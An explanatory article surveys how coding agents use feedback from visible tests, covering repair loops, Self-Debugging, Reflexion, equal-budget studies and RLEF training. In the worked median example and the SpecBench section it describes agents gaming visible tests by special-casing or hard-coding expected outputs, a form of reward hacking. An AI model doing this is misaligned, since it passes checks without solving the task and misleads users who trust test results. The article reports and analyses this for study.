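# Execution feedback from visible tests in coding agents

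## What does a coding agent learn from running visible tests?

A coding agent is a large language model that writes software by reading files, editing code, running commands and getting the output back. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, describe this as a loop of actions and observations, and call the interface that governs the model's tools and feedback the scaffold. Many of the commands are tests. A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the outcome with what the test's writer expected, so a failure gives the agent evidence that it could not get by rereading its code.

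Programmers have revised code until its tests pass for decades, and automatic repair tools did so before language models could program. But a test checks only one or a few inputs, and a program has to handle all of them. *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) describes a test suite as a specification made of inputs and outputs, and typically an incomplete one. An agent that works until its tests pass may have written what the user asked for, or it may have written a program that does so only on the tested inputs.

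To study what an agent learns from running visible tests, researchers split the tests into visible and hidden ones. The agent can see the results of visible tests, and sometimes their code, while it works. Papers also call these public, seen or validation tests. Researchers use hidden tests, also called private or held-out tests, only to judge the final program, and the agent never sees them.

### The loop

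*RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Meta, uses about the simplest version of the loop. Its tasks come from CodeContests, a collection of competitive programming problems with both public and private tests. Problems in the evaluation sets have between one and seven public tests, with a median of one. An episode is one attempt at a task, from the first prompt to the final submission, and runs as follows.

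1. The model receives the problem description and writes a program.
2. The scaffold runs the program on the visible tests.
3. If any test fails, the scaffold adds a message to the conversation. For each failed test it gives the input, followed by the expected and actual outputs, an error trace, or a note that the program ran out of time or memory.
4. The model writes a new program, with the description, its earlier programs and all the messages in its prompt.
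5. The episode stops when every visible test passes or when the model has used up its attempts, normally three.
6. The hidden tests judge the last program.

The message in step 3 is the execution feedback. Its failure detail is how much information it contains about a failed test, which can range from only a pass or fail to a full error trace.

An episode published by Gehring and colleagues shows what a model can learn from running visible tests. The problem asks for the largest remainder that one whole number can leave when divided by another, with both numbers between given limits. The model's first program answered 13 for the limits 8 and 26, where the right answer is 12. Its second program tried every divisor in turn, which was correct in principle but would have taken about two minutes for the largest case, and the model received feedback that execution took too long. The prompt did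 not mention a time limit, so the model could only discover it by exceeding it. The third program used a short formula and passed all the tests, including the hidden ones.

Commercial agents have looser rules for when to stop. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* explains that in Codex, the company's coding agent, the model either requests a tool call or writes a final answer. The agent runs each call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again until the model stops requesting calls. The loop itself doesn't require the model to run or pass a test. Anthropic's *Best practices*, a guide to the company's agent Claude Code, advises users to supply a check that the agent can run, because otherwise the agent stops when the work looks done. Given a check, the agent reads the result and keeps revising until the check passes.

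### Feedback and reward

"Learn" can mean using new information in the prompt or changing the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Execution feedback is text that the model reads during an episode, so it changes the prompt but not the weights. The feedback is gone when the episode ends, so the same model starting the same task afresh is as likely as before to make the same first mistake.

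Reward is a number that training is designed to increase. Gehring and colleagues compute it at the end of each episode: 1 if the final program passes every visible and hidden test, −1 if it fails any of them. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make behaviour similar to what led to a high reward more likely. The model being trained is called the policy, meaning a rule that picks the next action from what it has observed so far. The policy receives the feedback as text, but not the reward, which affects how later versions of the policy respond to feedback.

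An agent can therefore use feedback without any training, and a training run can use rewards without showing the model any test results. Gehring and colleagues use both feedback and rewards, and they give two reasons for keeping some tests out of the feedback. The first is that a small visible suite runs faster than the full one. The second is that their feedback messages contain the expected outputs, which a model could copy into its next program. A program that only copied those outputs would fail the hidden tests used for the reward.

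### A worked example

Suppose a coding agent has to write a program that returns the median of a list of numbers. Two visible tests check that [3, 1, 2] gives 2 and that [5] gives 5. The agent's first program returns the element at the middle position in the list.

```python
def median(xs):
    return xs[len(xs) // 2]
```

The program doesn't sort the list. It passes the test on [5], because a one-element list is always in order, but for [3, 1, 2] it returns 1. Feedback in the style of Gehring and colleagues would give the input, the expected output 2 and the actual output 1. If the test is right, this proves that the program is wrong. The wrong answer is also a strong hint about the cause, since 1 is the middle element of the unsorted list.

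Now consider three repairs.

- The special-casing program adds a line that checks whether the list is [3, 1, 2] and, if so, returns 2. Special-casing means code that recognises a particular test input and returns the expected answer without solving the general problem.
- The sorting program sorts the list before it takes the middle element.
- The complete program sorts the list, averages the two middle values when the length is even, and raises a ValueError (Python's standard error for an unacceptable value) when the list is empty.

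All three pass both visible tests, so the loop stops in each case. The hidden tests are [9, 7, 8], which should give 8; [4, 1, 3, 2], which should give 2.5; and an empty list, which should raise ValueError. The last column of the table shows the share of visible tests passed minus the share of hidden tests passed.

| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed | Difference in percentage points |
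|---|---|---|---|
| First program | 1 of 2 | 0 of 3 | 50 |
| Special-casing | 2 of 2 | 0 of 3 | 100 |
| Sorting | 2 of 2 | 1 of 3 | 67 |
| Complete | 2 of 2 | 3 of 3 | 0 |

The special-casing program returns 7 for [9, 7, 8] and 3 for [4, 1, 3, 2]. On the empty list it crashes with an IndexError, which is the wrong kind of error. The sorting program returns 8 for [9, 7, 8], but its results on the other two lists are the same as the special-casing program's.

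Feedback can help an agent fix its program. An agent that read the failure message and added a sort now has a program that works for every odd-length list, and without running the test it might have submitted the broken one. But the same message also contains the input and the expected answer, which are all the agent needs to write the special-casing program. After either repair, the failure messages stop. Neither visible test uses an even-length or an empty list, so rerunning them gives the agent no information about how to turn the sorting program into the complete one. For that, the agent has to rely on the task description and what the model already knows about medians.

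Anthropic's *Claude 4 best practices* gives users a sample prompt instruction that forbids hard-coded values and adds, "Tests are there to verify correctness, not to define the solution."

*Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) describes a case very like the median example that happened with real code, years before coding agents. The paper studied GenProg, a repair tool that deletes and copies pieces of a faulty program until the tests pass. GenProg doesn't read a task description, so the tests are its only guide to what the program should do. In this case, it was given a student's homework program for finding the median of three integers. The student had missed a case, and the program passed five of the six tests that GenProg could use and six of the seven that the researchers held back. After GenProg's patch, the program passed all six visible tests but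 only five of the seven hidden ones, and it gave 8 as the median of 6, 2 and 8.

GenProg makes random choices, and another run on the same program with the same six tests produced a patch that returns the third number whenever neither of the other two qualifies. This patch is correct for any three integers. Both patches pass all six visible tests, so the results don't distinguish them.

### Test overfitting and the visible-hidden gap

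Smith and colleagues borrowed the term "overfitting" from machine learning to describe the bad patch. A statistical model overfits when it does well on its training data and badly on held-out data. Similarly, a program overfits when it passes the tests it was fitted to but fails other tests of the same specification. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models that fix reported issues in real code repositories. In this setting, the model's weights never change, and only the code is fitted to the tests.

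The difference in the table's last column is the visible-hidden gap. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, write it as

Δ(c) = s_val(c) − s_test(c),

where c is the program, s_val its pass rate on the visible tests and s_test its pass rate on the hidden ones. The number means something only if the two suites test the same specification, and Zhao and colleagues designed theirs with this in mind. For an SQL database, the visible tests exercise features such as joining and grouping one at a time, and the hidden tests combine them in a single query. The specification already demands that the combinations work, so the hidden tests add no requirement.

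Zhao and colleagues call Δ the reward hacking gap and take a positive value as a sign that the agent gamed the visible tests. The median example suggests some caution about that. The special-casing program, which does game the tests, has a gap of 100 points, but the sorting program has a gap of 67 points even though it is an honest attempt that overlooked two cases. Someone has to read the code to tell whether a positive gap comes from gaming or from an oversight.

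The gap can also widen as a program improves. The first program passes none of the three hidden tests and the sorting program passes one, but the gap grows from 50 to 67 points because the visible score rises more than the hidden score. A program that fails every visible and hidden test has a gap of zero, so the gap is informative only alongside the hidden pass rate.

Hidden tests also have limits, because they check only a finite sample of what the specification requires. If the complete program sorted the caller's list in place instead of sorting a copy, it would pass all three hidden tests but lose the list's original order, which the rest of the software might need. The score also depends on which tests are in the sample. If the hidden tests included ten more odd-length lists, the same sorting program would pass 11 of 13 and look nearly finished.

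Hidden tests can also be unfair. The request "return the median of a list" doesn't say that an empty list should raise a ValueError, although convention supports it. According to Python's documentation, the built-in median function in the *statistics* module averages the two middle values and raises a StatisticsError on empty data. Cafiero (2023) notes that a StatisticsError is a kind of ValueError, so an agent that just called this function would pass all three hidden tests. But a user who wanted an empty list to return nothing could have typed the same request.

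Flawed hidden tests are a practical problem in professional benchmarks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 repository tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently. The auditors found material flaws in the tests or the description in 59.4% of them. One task's hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a working fix fails if it gives the function another name. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in a successor benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, are broken, some because their tests demand too much and some because they check so little that an incomplete fix can pass. Overly demanding hidden tests make the gap between visible and hidden test results look too large, while tests that check too little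 make it look too small.

### Where visible tests come from

The two median tests came with the task, like the public tests in CodeContests and the visible suites in SpecBench, which average 59 tests per task. Such tests are the most trustworthy kind because whoever supplies them usually knows what the program should do, but they cover only what their writer thought to include or chose to reveal.

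A long-running repository normally has tests already, and an agent can run them to find out whether its change has broken something. The agent learns much less about whether the change does what the user wanted because, as Ahmed and colleagues point out, existing tests check existing behaviour. To check the new behaviour, it would need a fail-to-pass test, which fails on the original code and passes on the reference fix. Developers tend to write that test along with the fix, so it does not exist when the agent starts work. SWE-bench, the benchmark family behind the OpenAI audit of 138 tasks, takes such tests from the human fix and keeps them hidden from the agent.

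The remaining kind is generated tests, which a model writes from the task description. They can target the new behaviour directly, but they can be wrong. *REAgent* (2026) checked generated tests against the reference fixes of three benchmarks and found that only 12.97% were correct when a model wrote them without further guidance; its own method reached between 23% and 46%. Chen and colleagues warn that a wrong expectation can send a repair in the wrong direction. Wrong code can also pass a wrong test. For example, an agent that wrongly believes the median of [4, 1, 3, 2] is 3 will write the sorting program and then a test that expects 3, which the program will pass. Ahmed and colleagues found that more than a fifth of the patches that passed generated tests failed the hidden ones.

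## Do self-debugging and reflection gain from feedback or from extra attempts?

An agent that retries after failing a visible test gets a failure message and a second attempt, while an agent that submits its first program gets neither. A language model normally picks its output partly at random, so the second attempt can succeed even if the failure message didn't help. An experiment that compares a repair loop with a single attempt therefore can't separate the effect of feedback from the effect of the extra attempt.

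Self-Debugging and Reflexion, two repair methods from 2023, both reported large gains over a single attempt. When later researchers compared repair with the same number of attempts made without feedback, much of the gain disappeared, and for very small models all of it did. Stronger models seem to benefit from the feedback itself, but how much depends largely on whether they can work out why their programs failed.

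### Self-Debugging

*Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses prompting alone to get a model to debug its own code. The prompt contains a few worked examples of debugging, which the model follows on a new task.

Self-Debugging adds an explanation step to the usual loop of writing, running and revising code. After the scaffold runs the program on any available tests, the model explains the program line by line in plain words. The explanation and the test result both go into the prompt for the revision. The loop ends when the feedback indicates that the program is correct, or after ten turns. Most successful repairs took no more than three turns. The explanation step is modeled on "rubber duck debugging", in which programmers explain their code aloud to a toy duck until they notice the mistake.

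One worked example is a function, translated from C++ to Python, that counts the zeros at the end of a factorial. Dividing two whole numbers in C++ drops the remainder, but Python's `/` operator keeps the fraction. The visible test's expected output for the input 9 is 1, but the Python program returns 1.8. The repair replaces `/` with `//`, which drops the remainder as C++ does.

Self-debugging can also run without tests. In the Spider benchmark, the model turns a question about a database into an SQL query, then checks the query by comparing its own explanation of it with the question. One question asks which customers have both "On Road" and "Shipped" orders. The model's query looks for single orders that have both statuses at once, and explaining it in words shows that it can never return anything. Debugging with explanations raised accuracy on Spider from 77.5% to 80.8% for Codex (an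 early OpenAI code model with the same name as the company's current agent). When the starting query was chosen from 32 samples, accuracy rose from 81.3% to 84.1%. The paper is known for these gains of two to three points with Codex, but GPT-3.5 gained 1.1 points and GPT-4 only 0.4.

The gains were larger where the model could run tests. TransCoder has 560 functions to translate from C++ to Python, with ten tests each, and MBPP has 500 short Python problems with three tests each. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. In the "one extra sample" column, the model wrote one new program whenever its first was wrong. In the "verdict only" column, it saw its failed program and a sentence saying the program was wrong.

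| Benchmark and model | First program | One extra sample | Verdict only | Test result | Test result and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransCoder, Codex | 80.4 | 84.5 | 89.3 | 91.6 | 92.5 |
| TransCoder, GPT-3.5 | 89.1 | 91.3 | 91.6 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| TransCoder, GPT-4 | 77.3 | 80.0 | 80.9 | 88.8 | 90.4 |
| MBPP, Codex | 61.4 | 65.4 | 68.2 | 69.4 | 69.8 |
| MBPP, GPT-3.5 | 67.6 | 72.6 | 70.8 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
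| MBPP, GPT-4 | 72.8 | 77.0 | 78.8 | 80.6 | 80.4 |

On TransCoder, all ten tests were visible to the model and were also used for scoring, so the scores can't show whether programs overfit the tests. On MBPP, the model was given one test and the other two stayed hidden. GPT-4's gain of nearly 8 points on MBPP is therefore better evidence of correct programs than its 13-point gain on TransCoder, although two hidden tests are a weak check.

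The last three columns all have a limit of ten turns, so the differences between them can't be due to more allowed attempts. The clearest case for feedback is GPT-4 on TransCoder, where the score rose from 77.3% to 80.9% with the bare verdict and to 88.8% with the test result. For Codex, however, the bare verdict alone accounted for 8.9 of the 12.1 points gained.

Chen and colleagues also conclude that debugging works better than throwing a wrong program away and sampling another. The table doesn't really establish this, because the sampling baseline got one extra program and debugging got up to ten turns. Even so, one extra sample was enough for GPT-3.5 on MBPP to edge past debugging with the test result. (That baseline did have some help, since it used all three tests to decide when the first program was wrong.)

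Debugging looks better on Spider, where Codex scored about the same by debugging one program (80.8%) as by choosing among 16 samples (80.7%). But Spider has no tests, so the sampling method had to choose by majority vote among the query results. With visible tests, a sampler can run each program and keep one that passes.

### Reflexion

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) adds a written reflection to the loop. After a failed attempt, the model reads its program and the test results and writes a short note about what went wrong and what to do next time. The scaffold stores the note in a memory, whose text it adds to the next prompt. For programming tasks, the memory holds one note. The paper calls this "verbal reinforcement learning", but the model's weights never change.

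For programming tasks, the model writes up to six visible tests per problem, and the benchmark's own tests stay hidden until the end. This separates feedback from judging more cleanly than TransCoder does. GPT-4's score rose from 80.1% to 91.0% on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, and from 7.5% to 15% on 40 hard LeetCode problems, or from three solved to six. On MBPP, its score fell from 80.1% to 77.1%, and Shinn and colleagues attribute the drop to wrong programs that passed the model's own tests.

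All these baselines are single attempts. Shinn and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed one at a time, on 50 hard HumanEval problems translated into Rust. GPT-4 solved 60% in a single attempt and 68% with the full method. With reflection but no tests, it solved 52%, because it couldn't tell when a program was already right and damaged it with further changes. With tests but no reflection, it solved 60%, the same as with a single attempt.

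That last result is weak evidence that extra attempts help little on their own, because the model used those attempts to edit its failed program, and no version of the experiment let it start over. The differences are also small, since 8 percentage points here is four problems.

### Giving both sides the same budget

To measure what extra attempts are worth without feedback, researchers use a score called pass@k. This is the probability that at least one of k independent samples passes the tests. If a model solves a certain task with probability p each time, then

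pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

In practice nobody knows p, so researchers draw n programs, where n is at least k, and count the number c that pass. The estimate is

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all groups of k programs that contain no passing one. Researchers then average the estimate over all the tasks.

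An equal-budget comparison allows repair and independent sampling the same number of model outputs or tokens, so that gains from extra attempts aren't credited to feedback. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving a task in one attempt, and a loop with one draft and four repairs solves it 80% of the time. The loop gains 50 points over a single attempt, but five independent samples would contain a correct program 83% of the time, so the model would have done slightly better by ignoring the feedback.

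Independent sampling still needs the tests to choose which program to keep and when to stop. An equal-budget comparison therefore measures whether the model gains from reading the test results, not how valuable the tests are as a filter. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) includes several baselines that use tests only as a filter. One, called escalation, switches to a more expensive model whenever a program fails an example test.

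*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known equal-budget test of repair. It used the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Meta's open model Code Llama. The model first writes several independent drafts. If none passes, it receives an error message for each draft and writes one or more repairs, each with a short explanation of the bug. Every draft and repair counts as one sample.

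GPT-4's results on 300 problems from APPS, a collection of interview and competition problems, depended on how the budget was split between drafts and repairs. With ten drafts and one repair of each, its pass rate was 1.05 times that of 20 independent samples. With two drafts and ten repairs of each, it was 0.97 times that of 22 independent samples. Olausson and colleagues suggest that more drafts make it more likely that at least one is close to a correct program. If there are only two drafts and both are based on bad ideas, all twenty repairs have to start from those ideas.

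GPT-4's best result on APPS was 8% above the baseline. GPT-3.5 improved only slightly on APPS, and only when it wrote many drafts, although its pass rate on the hardest problems rose by up to 34%. Code Llama improved by up to 10% on HumanEval. These gains are all relative, so a large percentage gain on hard problems may mean very few extra solutions.

Comparing methods by number of samples slightly favours repair, because it ignores the tokens used for written explanations. Olausson and colleagues repeated the analysis with tokens and found the same trends. This didn't address another limitation: they used the same tests to provide feedback and to evaluate the result, so a repair that hard-coded the answer to the only failing test would have counted as a success.

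### Is diagnosis the bottleneck?

Olausson and colleagues suspected that self-repair helps so little because models misdiagnose their own bugs. To test this, they had a stronger model explain the bugs while the weaker model still wrote the code. GPT-3.5 with explanations from GPT-4 outperformed both GPT-3.5 self-repair and independent sampling from GPT-3.5 at every budget. Code Llama with explanations from GPT-3.5 likewise outperformed its own self-repair and independent sampling at every budget.

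Sixteen people explained 40 programs that GPT-4 had got wrong, with two people on each program. GPT-4 then wrote 25 repairs for each human explanation and 25 for each of its own. Its repairs passed 33.3% of the time with its own explanations and 52.6% with the human ones. On the hardest problems, the pass rate was 3.7% with its own explanations and 14.7% with the human ones.

GPT-4 wrote all the repairs in this experiment from the same task descriptions and failed programs, and only the explanations changed. So it could often write the right code once somebody had told it what was wrong. The participants almost never supplied the code, as only 2 of their 80 explanations contained any pseudocode or Python beyond a single statement. Their explanations were better mainly because they were more accurate. Olausson and colleagues found 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations obviously inaccurate, compared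 with 7 of the participants' 80. The participants also suggested large changes somewhat more often, and they said they were unsure in seven cases, which GPT-4 never did.

This experiment is fairly strong evidence that diagnosis was a bottleneck for GPT-4 in 2023. It can't have been the only one, because nearly half of the repairs failed even with human help, including about 85% of those on the hardest problems. The experiment doesn't show that human explanations are worth the time they take, since nobody recorded how long the participants spent.

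*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) provides some indirect support by sorting the failures of seven newer models by error type. On HumanEval, the models repaired about 77% of name errors, which occur when a program uses a variable or function that it hasn't defined. The error message contains the missing name, so most of the diagnosis is already done. The models repaired only about 45% of assertion errors, where the program runs but gives the wrong answer and the model has to find out why. Faults in a program's logic may also be harder to fix, even after the model has found them.

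### Equal budgets on newer models

The models Olausson and colleagues tested are several generations old. Arimbur repeated the comparison on HumanEval with four models from 2024 and 2025, using either five attempts with feedback or five independent samples. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) ran a more tightly controlled experiment with up to eight retries on MBPP+, a version of MBPP with many more tests. Verma used small models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder family. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of weights.

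| Study | Model | Repair with feedback (%) | Independent samples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verma | Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 68.8 | 74.9 |
| Verma | Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 73.5 | 77.8 |
| Verma | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 81.0 | 82.0 |
| Arimbur | Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8 | 79.9 |
| Arimbur | Llama 4 Scout | 89.6 | 86.0 |
| Arimbur | Qwen3 32B | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| Arimbur | Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3 | 90.9 |

Repair does worse than sampling with small models but catches up as the models get stronger. The evidence for the stronger models is rather weak. With Llama 3.3 70B, repair leads by four problems out of 164. Arimbur also set the temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are, to zero for repair and 0.8 for sampling, so the two methods differed in more than feedback. The same tests were also used for both feedback and final scoring.

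Arimbur reports that repair used less than half as many tokens as sampling for Llama 3.3 70B. Some of this difference arose because repair stopped at the first success, while the sampler wrote all five programs for every problem. In Verma's experiment, both methods stopped at the first success, and sampling used fewer tokens for every model.

Verma also tried to find out which part of the feedback was responsible. In a placebo control, the model saw its failed program and a notice that it was wrong, with no details. Adding the failing input and the expected and actual values improved on this by 0, 2.6 and 0.8 points for the three models, and none of these differences was statistically significant. But merely showing the failed program lowered the 1.5B model's result by 6.1 points compared with a fresh attempt.

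Verma proposes that the cause is anchoring, meaning that the model stays too close to the program it is shown. Between 33% and 68% of retries were nearly identical to the failed program when the models saw it, compared with at most 14% when they started afresh. The 7B model anchored about as strongly as the smaller ones but lost less by it, presumably because its first programs were better. The penalty also appeared in another model family, DeepSeek-Coder, where it was 13.8 points for a model that solved only 20% of the problems on its first attempt.

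Adding a written reflection in the style of Reflexion slightly reduced anchoring. With it, the 7B model reached 82.8%, a score level with fresh sampling after accounting for chance, but it used two and a half times as many output tokens. Comparing feedback only with a single attempt would have hidden these results. Feedback raised the 1.5B model's score by 12.2 points over a single attempt, while sampling raised it by 18.3.

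*Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) tested three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on problems where none of eight earlier samples had passed the visible tests. This left 290 problem-model pairs. Each condition allowed four more attempts per pair, judged by hidden tests. Fresh sampling solved 26 pairs. Showing the model the failed program with facts from running it also solved 26, while showing the failed program alone solved 8.

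Both studies found that small models do worse when they see their failed program without details, and neither found that full feedback beats starting again. They disagree about the effect of those details. In İşcan's experiment, facts from execution led to 15 more solved pairs than generic advice of the same form, but the difference reversed in a smaller, separate sample. None of these studies trained a model to use feedback, whereas Gehring and colleagues did so before comparing one-turn with multi-turn solving.

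### Feedback that fits the failure

Feedback can also help for a reason that has little to do with the particular failure. Aphale and Singh (November 2026) tested this in *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, where Qwen2.5-Coder 7B wrote programs for a simulated robot arm to lift a cube or stack one cube on another. After a failure, the simulator reset and the model wrote a new program without seeing the old one, so the old program could not influence the new attempt.

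A simple set of rules sorted each failure into one of 14 types, each with fixed advice. For example, if the robot arm had picked up the cube and let go of it, the prompt told the model not to open the gripper after lifting. Within five retries, the model recovered 85.3% of 252 failed programs with this advice and 68.3% when it just tried again. The advantage held when both methods had the same number of tokens.

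Two controls weaken the case that feedback produced this gain. In one, the model received advice for a different type of failure, taken from other attempts at the same task. In the other, it got the same advice on every retry, whatever had gone wrong. Both recovered 86.1%. Given the statistical uncertainty, advice that fits the failure could add up to about five points, but most of the gain must have come from general tips about the task. A model can also be given such tips before its first attempt. When Aphale and Singh put the fixed advice into the first prompt, along with a slightly different instruction, success on the first attempt rose from 19.3% to 36.9%.

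Fresh attempts therefore account for most of the recoveries in this study, and reusable advice accounts for most of the rest. The advice can also do harm. On a task where the arm has to hold a nut by the rim, recovery fell from 97.5% to 82.5% with advice to grasp objects at the centre. Asking the model to edit its failed program gave a recovery rate of only 21.4%. This fits Verma's account of anchoring, but the wording of the instruction also changed, so anchoring may not be the whole reason. A 32B model solved the same 52 of 55 failures with or without the advice.

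Feedback did much better in an October 2026 study that used a current model. In *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems*, Arya, Mora and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 write lists of rules for moving around a grid. An agent following the rules has to visit three goals in order and avoid a moving obstacle, and its moves sometimes slip sideways. A model checker, a program that calculates the probability of failure exactly or within tight bounds, tested each list on three small maps. The final rules were then scored on maps the model had never seen, some much larger, so a list that only suited the visible maps would not have scored well.

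On maps with randomly placed obstacles, the rules met all the requirements on 91.3% of the unseen maps when Claude received feedback, and on 77.0% when it started afresh each time. Both methods used about 56 model calls and ended with the same automatic search for small improvements. The feedback method also included a good deal of fresh sampling, because its budget covered eight separate drafts with up to six revisions each. Its lead was about as large on a second group of maps with regular layouts, but results there varied a lot between runs, and Arya and colleagues report a statistically significant lead only for the random maps. On a Mars rover task, both methods scored 100%.

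The feedback in this study was unusually informative. In one case it showed that 19.3% of runs failed from a particular square, which rule had chosen the move, and how likely that move was to end in a collision. Claude added a condition to that rule to exclude risky moves, and the change applied on every map. The feedback omitted the best move for each square so that the model couldn't hard-code it. An ordinary unit test reports the program's wrong output and perhaps an error trace, and the model has to find the faulty line by itself. That may be why repair gained more here than in the experiments with unit tests, although the model was also newer and the task was quite different.

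## Can reinforcement learning teach a model to use test failures?

Most of the equal-budget comparisons tested off-the-shelf models, which may be bad at repairing code because they weren't trained to do it. Reinforcement learning from execution feedback (RLEF) makes the repair loop part of training. Before RLEF, Meta's Llama 3.1 models did about as well with three independent programs as with one program and two repairs. Afterwards they did much better with repairs, and control experiments by Gehring and colleagues suggest that the failure messages are part of the reason.

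In most of the later experiments, models trained on test failures also write better first programs, before seeing any test fail, and this accounts for much of their lead.

### How RLEF works

RLEF trains the model on CodeContests problems in the three-attempt loop, which stops early once a program passes the visible tests. The reward at turn t includes a task reward, r_t. At the end of the episode, r_t is 1 if the final program passes all the tests and −1 if it doesn't. For any response that contains no valid code, r_t is −0.2.

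The small penalty is there because the tests scored only the last response, and in early experiments models could drift into writing invalid code in the earlier ones.

The full reward also includes a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

R_t = r_t − β log( π(a_t | c_t) / ρ(a_t | c_t) ).

Here a_t is the model's response, c_t is the conversation so far, π is the policy and ρ is the model before training. If the policy has become more likely than the original model to write a response, the logarithm is positive and the reward falls. This keeps the policy from moving far from the original model unless doing so raises the reward from the tests. The constant β, set to 0.05, controls the strength of the penalty.

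The training algorithm is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). It uses a second network, V, to predict how much reward is still to come from a given point in the conversation. The advantage of a response is

A_t = (R_t + R_{t+1} + … + R_T) − V(c_t),

where T is the last turn. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

Under these rules, a correct third program earns the same task reward as a correct first one, so starting with a wrong program doesn't reduce that reward if the policy later repairs it. But a program that passes the visible tests and fails a hidden one ends the episode with a reward of −1 and no chance of repair, so training also favours programs that handle cases the visible tests don't cover.

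### Results on CodeContests

The table gives the percentage of the 165 test problems solved with a budget of three programs per problem. "Independent" means the model wrote all three without feedback.

| Model | Independent, before RLEF | With feedback, before RLEF | Independent, after RLEF | With feedback, after RLEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.8 | 10.5 | 9.7 | 16.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.2 | 27.5 | 30.3 | 40.1 |

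(Parts of the paper's text give 38.0% instead of 40.1% for the trained 70B model.)

Before training, the 8B model did slightly worse with feedback than with independent sampling, and the 70B model did slightly better. GPT-4o, which Gehring and colleagues tested but did not train, also did worse with feedback, at 24.3% against 25.3%. After training, feedback raised the 8B model's score by 6.3 points and the 70B model's by 9.8 points.

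This comparison slightly disadvantages independent sampling because the models ran at a temperature of 0.2, where programs for the same problem tend to be similar. Gehring and colleagues repeated the comparison at a temperature of 1.0, with larger budgets and ten submissions per problem. The trained models still did better with three, five or ten turns than with independent programs, and five turns worked best.

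Training helps less when models get more tries. With 100 programs and ten submissions, RLEF raised the 8B model's score from 24.8% to 28.7% and the 70B model's from 50.3% to 54.5%. Gehring and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning reduced the variety of the models' programs, and variety matters more when a model has many tries.

The skill also transferred only partly to other benchmarks. On HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, the 70B model's score with feedback rose from 75.0% to 80.4% after training. But its score with independent programs rose by the same 5.4 points, so the advantage of feedback stayed at 1.8 points. The 8B model did seem to get better at using feedback, which lowered its score by 1.4 points before training and raised it by 2.0 points afterwards.

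### Separating feedback from practice

Training on thousands of competition problems can make a model better at solving them even without feedback. To measure this effect, Gehring and colleagues trained the same models on one program per episode, then tested them in the three-program loop. The 70B model reached 32.9%, so ordinary practice accounts for 5.4 points of its 12.6-point gain. The 8B model rose only from 10.5% to 10.9%.

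A second control, run only on the 8B model, kept the three programs per episode but removed the failure messages. After each program, the model received only a prompt to try again. The trained model scored 10.9% on the test set, compared with 16.0% for full RLEF, so three tries and a reward were not enough to produce the gain. On the validation problems, however, training without failure messages raised the score from 8.9% to 12.2%, about 40% of the gain from full RLEF.

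The no-feedback control removed early stopping as well as the test messages, so it doesn't prove that the model benefits from reading the messages. The model always wrote three programs and only the last one counted, so the visible tests could no longer keep it from replacing a correct program with a wrong one.

Gehring and colleagues addressed this gap with a random-feedback control. They took models already trained with RLEF and, whenever a program failed, showed them failure messages from a wrong solution to an unrelated problem. The loop still stopped when a program passed the real visible tests, so only the content of the messages changed. The models repaired far fewer errors, and their pass@1, here the chance that a single episode ends with a correct program, also fell. Allowing more turns lowered pass@1 further, whereas with real feedback more turns kept raising it.

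Pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten episodes succeeds, fell only slightly. Apparently the models keep producing varied programs whatever the message contains, and over ten episodes one is often right. Relevant feedback makes each repair more likely to work.

This is good evidence that the trained models respond to the content of the messages, but it probably overstates how much the content helps. A message about an unrelated problem can mislead the model during a repair, which a plain notice of failure would not do. Verma's placebo, a notice without details, would have been a fairer comparison. The control also changed the feedback only after training, so it can't show what the model would have learned from useless messages.

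About a third of the 70B model's improvement comes from better first drafts, as its score with independent programs rose by 4.1 points. The 8B model's score with independent programs fell by 2.1 points, so all of its improvement comes from later attempts. After training, both models' first programs gave fewer wrong answers but exceeded the time limit more often.

Some of the improvement in later attempts must come from variety. Before training, the models often resubmitted the same program despite the failure message, much like the anchoring Verma found in small models. After training, they made larger edits. Gehring and colleagues attribute a major part of the gain to better first programs and more varied attempts, and a further part to the use of feedback. They don't quantify these parts, and the controls don't allow anyone to do so exactly.

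### Learning from examples instead

Training a model to imitate successful repairs would take less compute than reinforcement learning. Gehring and colleagues collected 313,639 successful episodes from the untrained 70B model and trained both models to write the final, correct program in each. This is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from fixed examples and gets no reward for its own attempts. It left the test scores almost unchanged, at 10.0% for the 8B model and 27.2% for the 70B model. Putting worked examples in the prompt lowered the 70B model's score to 20.3%.

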